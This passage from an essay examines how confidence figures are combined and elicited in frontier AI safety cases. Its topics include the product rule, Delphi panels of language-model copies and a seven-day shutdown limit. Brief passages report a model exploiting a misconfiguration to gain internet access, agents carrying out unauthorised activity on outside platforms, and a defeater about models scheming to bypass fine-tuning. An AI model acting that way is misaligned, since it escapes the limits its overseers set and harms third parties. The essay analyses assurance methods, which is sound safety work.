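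The two methods can also disagree about testing and static analysis. In the conversion Herd and colleagues use, 0.95 belief with 0.05 uncertainty corresponds to 38 favourable observations, and 0.90 belief with 0.10 uncertainty corresponds to 18. Pooling them gives 56 observations, which convert back to 0.966 belief with 0.034 uncertainty. If the assessor calls the two techniques alternatives instead, the belief is 0.995, the same as with the product of doubts, and the remaining doubt or uncertainty is about one-seventh as large. It is hard to say which description is correct, because each technique is a separate argument for the same claim and also reinforces the other.

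For each link in the argument, Herd and colleagues ask how strongly to believe the conclusion if its support is true and how strongly if the support is false. An assessor could use the second answer to account for the kind of fallback missing from the 89.5% example. In their worked example, however, they assume that the conclusion is false whenever its support is. They also allow for some uncertainty in every inference, so even complete confidence in all the evidence gives only 0.86 belief in the top claim. They concede that evidence is often not independent, for instance when several performance measures rely on the same dataset or AI model.

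When each step builds on the one before, Bloomfield and Rushby again multiply the steps' probabilities. Their example is the seven-day limit in Barrett and colleagues' cyber case, where the developer has to detect a novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days of detecting it, and take the model offline within one more day. The result is the same low figure as under the old product rule, but Bloomfield and Rushby now consider it exact.

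The product is exactly the probability that all three stages meet their own deadlines, but the claim above them in the argument is only that the model is offline within seven days. If detection takes two days and revision takes three, the developer has missed a deadline but can still finish a day early. So even in this example the product is a lower bound on the probability of the seven-day claim, and the actual probability depends on how late the stages tend to be.

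Choosing one rule for each claim would take nearly two hours in an argument that Diemert and Weber model, which has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence. This assumes, as they do, that each decision about how confidence moves up the argument takes half a minute on average. Half a minute may be enough to see that a claim needs all its parts, but probably not to decide whether testing and static analysis would miss the same fault. Diemert and Weber don't test whether the resulting figures are accurate.

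### Comparing the rules with known outcomes

No published critique of the new rules seems to have appeared by September 2026. Herd and colleagues, who work on the same problem, don't discuss them. Bloomfield and Rushby thank Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo for a "challenging critique" of some of the derivations, but don't describe the objections. Bloomfield and Rushby's project page lists only one application of Assurance 2.0, an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. The entry doesn't mention the new rules.

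So far, only derivations and invented examples support the rules. Bloomfield and Rushby propose comparing their method with Daw, Beecher and Holloway's informal approach to reducing assurance for less critical systems. This would show whether the two approaches agree, but both could be wrong even if they do.

The claim about unreachable code would allow a better test, because researchers can plant such code in some programs and leave it out of others. Assessors who don't know which is which would see the test results and the static analysis, and state their confidence from each. Suppose they arrive at 95% and 90% for 400 programs, with 90% confidence that the techniques are independent. The rules then make very different predictions:

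| Calculation | Confidence | Programs expected to contain unreachable code |
|---|---|---|
| Product of doubts, independence assumed | 99.5% | 2 |
| Product of doubts, with the fallback | 99% | 4 |
| Better single source | 95% | 20 |
| Product of doubts times the side-claim | 89.5% | 42 |

An experiment of this size could easily distinguish 4 from 20 or 42, but not 2 from 4. A similar experiment could test the weighted average. If assessors gave the confidences from the hazard example for 200 small control programs, the weighted average would predict that about 19 programs fail at least one of the three cases. If the claim needs all three subclaims, between 40 and 70 should fail at least one.

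Before that, researchers could give several assessors the same steps and ask which rule applies to each. This would be cheap, and if the assessors often disagreed, the method would have a serious problem however accurate its formulas were. The larger experiments would also have to check the input probabilities separately. If claims that assessors rate 95% likely after testing turn out to be true only 85% of the time, the combined figure will be wrong under every rule in the table.

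## Where the starting probabilities come from, and a trial on a frontier AI safety case

Every propagation rule requires someone to supply a confidence figure for each leaf. Some figures are easy to supply. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that an AI system scored no higher than a certain baseline in a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation result confirms the claim, so an assessor can enter 100%. Engineers can estimate other figures from records, such as using the past failure rate of similar sensors to estimate how likely several sensors are to fail on one mission.

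Forecasts are harder to assign probabilities to. In the cyber case, the successful test of the emergency protocol can't show whether executives would switch off a product that earns money. Bloomfield and Rushby leave such probabilities to the assessors or to subject experts, preferably by consensus. When Barrett and colleagues tried to apply Assurance 2.0, they found no procedure for producing them.

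Asking experts for probabilities in a systematic way is called expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, which goes back at least to 1963, each expert first answers alone. The experts then see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own, and after a few rounds the organiser combines the results. Answering alone stops the most forceful person from setting the figure. But when the answers converge in later rounds, the experts may have learned from one another or simply followed the majority.

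The wording of the question also affects the result. For most leaves, Assurance 2.0 needs one probability for the claim, given the evidence, and another for the side-claim that the evidence is relevant. In an illustration by Barrett and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that a shutdown will happen on time and 70% confident that the test was realistic. Multiplying these gives 56%. But if she had already lowered the first figure because the test seemed unrealistic, multiplying counts that doubt twice, and her confidence in the claim should be 80%. To avoid this, the organiser has to ask her to assume the test was realistic when she gives the first figure.

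### A base rate that nobody knows

Experts can also answer the wrong question. In the earlier example of a medical test, 1% of people are ill and 10% of healthy people get a false alarm. Among 1,000 people, the test correctly identifies 10 and gives 99 healthy people a false alarm, so someone with a positive result has a 9% chance of being ill. A typical mistake is to say 90%, because the test is wrong for only 10% of healthy people, but this overlooks the base rate, which is the share of all people tested who are ill.

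Suppose an AI evaluation passes every harmless model and 10% of dangerous ones. An assessor could make the same mistake by concluding that a model that passes is 90% likely to be harmless. The probability also depends on what share of all such models are dangerous. It is 99.9% if 1% are dangerous, about 91% if half are, and 53% if 90% are.

Doctors can look up how common a disease is, but nobody has a comparable figure for the share of dangerous models in a generation that companies are only beginning to build. Experience with weaker models may be a poor guide. Two experts who agree about the evaluation can therefore reasonably give very different probabilities for the leaf.

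### Coherent or calibrated

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If an assessor gives 95% to a shutdown within one day and 90% to a shutdown within two days, those probabilities are incoherent, because any shutdown within one day is also a shutdown within two. A colleague can spot this error without knowing anything about the company.

An assessor is calibrated if her probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that about 90% of the claims to which she gives 90% are true. Her probabilities can be coherent but badly calibrated. For example, she might give 99% to a shutdown within one day and 99.5% to a shutdown within two days, at companies that nearly always hesitate for a week. The propagation rules can only keep her probabilities coherent.

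Agreement between experts doesn't establish calibration either, and it can be hard to get. In Cyra and Górski's experiment, even the same student typically gave different answers when judging the same conclusion twice.

Developers also have a reason to want high probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest appointing challengers inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws. They cite an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

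They expect the opposing biases to cancel out, at least in large part. That seems more plausible for arguments than for numbers. If the developer says 95% and the challenger says 60%, there is no reason to think the truth lies halfway between. But discovering a new way that a missile could be launched by accident is valuable whatever probability the reviewer attaches to it.

Researchers can calibrate the person or method behind a judgement about a one-off system, but not the single judgement itself, because the claim will be either true or false and a probability of 95% is compatible with both. To do this, they have to look at other claims. They might ask the assessors questions from the same field with known answers, or record leaf claims from earlier safety cases and check them later.

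Even a short record of this kind could be useful. Suppose a company gave a probability of 95% to each of 20 leaves, and five turned out to be false. If 95% had been the right figure and the leaves were independent, the chance of five or more being false would have been only about 1 in 400. The company would have good reason to distrust its other 95% figures.

Failures during use can be added to this record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Anyone who had given a high probability to the leaf "our evaluations will reveal the serious failures" would have to record a miss. But the next model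 and its evaluations will be different, so the record never applies perfectly to the current case.

### Fifty copies of one language model

Barrett and colleagues wanted to try the Delphi method but had neither the access to human experts nor the time to engage them, so they used a language model instead. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each receive a description of a possible event and one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst.
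2. Each copy gives a probability for the event.
3. A program calculates the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers differ. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, each copy receives a summary of the answers and gives a new one, for up to five rounds.
5. The final figure is a weighted average, in which copies whose answers changed least from round to round count for more.

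The researchers validated the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and their outcomes were known by the time of the study. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus forecasters' and better calibrated on these questions. Barrett and colleagues say the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the human forecasts could draw on more than six months of additional news. Either the result is impressive, or it suggests that calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecast.

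Consider 200 claims, half of them true. One assessor gives every claim 50%. She is perfectly calibrated, but her probabilities don't help distinguish true claims from false ones. Another gives 90% to 100 of the claims, of which 85 turn out to be true, and 10% to the rest, of which 15 turn out to be true. He is slightly overconfident but far more useful, and his Brier score is 0.13 compared with her 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A panel that avoids extreme probabilities could similarly do well on calibration while giving less information about which events will happen.

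The panel also differed most from the human forecasters on political and organisational questions, whose outcomes depended on shifting alliances or strategic decisions. A safety-case question of this kind is whether executives will follow a shutdown protocol under pressure.

The copies tended to disagree more on the questions that the panel got wrong, so disagreement might be a useful warning sign. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

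Agreement between the copies is less reassuring than agreement between people, because all fifty have the same training and are likely to make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all fifty reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent experts. The weighting doesn't correct for this, and it gives a copy that repeats the same wrong figure in every round more weight than one that corrects itself.

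### The same answer ten times

Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters would prove justified. The defeaters came from Goemans and colleagues' 2024 template for the cyber argument. The table shows the average and standard deviation across ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
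| Threat actors' datasets undermine evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut the system down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Developers have limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 |
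| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

The small differences between runs show that the procedure is reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues rightly value because an outsider can repeat it and check the result. But the standard deviation measures how much the model's answers vary by chance, and it could be just as small if all ten runs were wrong in the same direction.

Barrett and colleagues also partly chose how much the answers varied, by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. They set it high to get diverse opinions, an adjustment nobody can make to a panel of human experts. The answers were too similar at a temperature of zero and useless at two. Results were much the same between 1 and 1.75, so the exact setting within that range may not matter much.

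The intervals they calculated for the Metaculus questions involve a similar choice, because they treated each estimate as if it rested on ten observations. If every probability was equally plausible beforehand, an estimate of 70% then gets an interval from about 39% to 89%. Assuming a hundred observations instead would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%, without any new evidence about the event.

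It is also unclear how far the validation on Metaculus questions applies to defeaters, because those questions had definite outcomes. The defeater "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no date and no agreed test, and one could argue for a probability close to 100%, since some attacks surely may stay undisclosed. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%. This might mean that the doubts are about equally serious, or that the panel defaults to around two thirds when a worry sounds reasonable.

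Taken literally, the estimates would be enough to reject the argument as it stood. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them was justified would be about 0.03%, and no dependence between them could raise it above 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to eliminate or reduce most of the defeaters.

They don't propose replacing human experts yet. They expect people to serve on such panels in the near term, with or without help from language models. GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model, and newer ones may well forecast better. To find out whether they do for safety cases, researchers would have to test them on leaf claims with known outcomes.

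### A seven-day limit at 21.8%

The central part of the trial concerned the seven-day limit for detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI system offline. The limit matters because another part of the argument relies on the claim that no novel attack has caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and on the inference that an attack using AI wouldn't either.

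Barrett and colleagues invented the following values for illustration, without using the panel:

| Stage | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The product of the last column is 21.8%. The doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to more than 100%, so the sum of doubts leaves no confidence. Multiplying by the 80% probability of the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay reduces the product to about 17%.

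They then worked backwards from the confidence a decision-maker might want. The fragment has seven figures to fill in, one for each stage's evidence and side-claim, and one for the side-claim about delays. If all seven are equal, reaching 95% overall requires each to be 99.27% under the product rule, or 99.29% under the sum of doubts. These requirements don't depend on the invented values. Barrett and colleagues thought that such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims in the fragment, and that 95% might still be too low for a high-risk system.

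An assessor who has no prior opinion and uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes would need 141 realistic drills without a failure to give the shutdown leaf a probability of 99.3%. At one drill a month, that would take almost twelve years. A panel that favours moderate probabilities would seldom produce a figure that high, and a test on 100 questions couldn't show whether it was accurate.

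The records for the detection leaf also omit attacks that nobody has detected, so they make detection look quicker and more complete than it is. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. They also see a difficulty in how Assurance 2.0 treats residual doubts. Assessors are supposed to estimate the risk that monitoring will miss a novel attack, but they may not know how such an attack would work or what harm it would do.

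Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule for general use, but they consider it exact here, so in their view the rule is not to blame for the low result. The developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack, and 81% is already the chance of a timely revision given timely detection. Likewise, 56% is the chance of a timely removal given that both earlier stages have succeeded. Multiplying such figures requires no assumption of independence.

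(They write that the definitions of the detection and removal subclaims have this conditional form. Detection comes first, so they presumably mean revision and removal. Their figure of 21.8% also leaves out the side-claim about delays.)

Whether the product is exact depends on what the assessor meant by 81% and 56%. If she estimated each stage separately, the chance that all three meet their deadlines could be anywhere from zero to 48%. A quick revision could also make up for a late detection.

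Even so, any correct calculation would give a low figure. If there is only a 48% chance of detecting every attack on time, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds can't be higher than 48%. A company that wants a better figure has to improve its monitoring or change its plan. But the 21.8% is calculated from invented inputs and covers only confidence in the response plan. An AI system that can't produce novel attacks would be safe even if the plan failed.

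### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculation is more useful for comparisons than for an absolute figure, and they use it to decide which defeater to investigate first. One defeater is evidence that attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and the other is evidence that staff ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure. With all the weights set to one, their score is:

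priority = (probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence if it isn't) ÷ effort

The inputs are again hypothetical. The defeater about detection has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives 1.38. The defeater about shutdown has a probability of 0.65, a gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, which gives 0.85. The team should therefore investigate the detection defeater first.

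That advice is sensible, but it hardly depends on the calculated confidence. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and their order would be the same. Barrett and colleagues notice that the gains are about ten times smaller than the probabilities and recommend trying different weights. They also say that before calculating a score, teams should deal with any defeater that challenges a reasoning step or would force a major redesign, which teams could do without any probabilities.

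### How developers describe their confidence

In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue misaligned goals. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the case had to explain how the company had "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". The phrase doesn't specify how small an acceptable risk is, or how sure the author must be that the company has achieved it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of one in ten million per year, which would give a reviewer a specific figure to dispute.

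In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the new and complex behaviours that emerge at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

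That explanation would also be a good reason not to publish a probability. If a company can't yet write an argument to nuclear standards, a precise figure at the top would mislead readers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these requirements give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". The comparison is with its earlier practice and does not show how much doubt remains.

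OpenAI had meanwhile made at least one decision that depended on the answer. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that it halted training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards. The people who approved the restart must have judged the remaining risk small enough, whether or not they put a number on it.

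Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, which would be defeaters in a safety case. A company can repair a vulnerability without agreeing on a probability, which may be one reason outside reviewers are useful even when nobody can calculate confidence.

Describing a risk in words is reasonable for a developer that can't defend a figure, but it leaves no record to learn from. If the developer calls a risk acceptable and an accident follows, it can reply that unlikely things happen. That reply would be hard to believe if the developer had assigned a 99% probability to each of twenty such claims and three had failed.

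### Severe harm without a standard

Bloomfield and Rushby's guidance is to use probability mainly for less critical systems. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought AI models were still at the lower end of criticality for cyber misuse, so engineers might be able to use a calculated confidence to decide when they had done enough. The trial suggested that they could not, because if a small fragment needs 99.3% confidence at every point, the figure for a whole safety case may never reach the required threshold.

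The strongest models no longer seem to belong at the lower end. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singh reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents. Developers would find it hard to argue that such models are incapable of harm. They would need to argue from safeguards or the models' behaviour instead, and they would need more confidence in that argument.

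For systems like these, the guidance implies maximum effort and a strict judgement of soundness. An aircraft developer who follows it without estimating any probabilities still has DO-178C's objectives to meet. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "emerging" standards such as ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. A frontier AI developer that doesn't use probabilities either must therefore decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

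The guidance is therefore more useful to a frontier developer as a warning than as a complete method. It gives the developer good reason not to deploy a system just because a calculated probability has passed 95%, and not to let a high probability outweigh an unresolved defeater. The developer still needs to state how large a risk it would accept, and can do so in the claim itself.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would make safety cases easier to compare, but they wouldn't immediately justify a failure rate, because a new AI standard would at first lack the kind of safety record that supports the aviation guidelines.

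The new body could begin such a record by asking companies to write down a probability for each leaf before deployment and to report later which leaves proved false. A single company releases only a few models a year, but several companies with a hundred leaves per safety case could soon check whether about 90% of the leaves they rated at 90% were true. Checking a figure of 99.3% would take much longer because false leaves would be rare.
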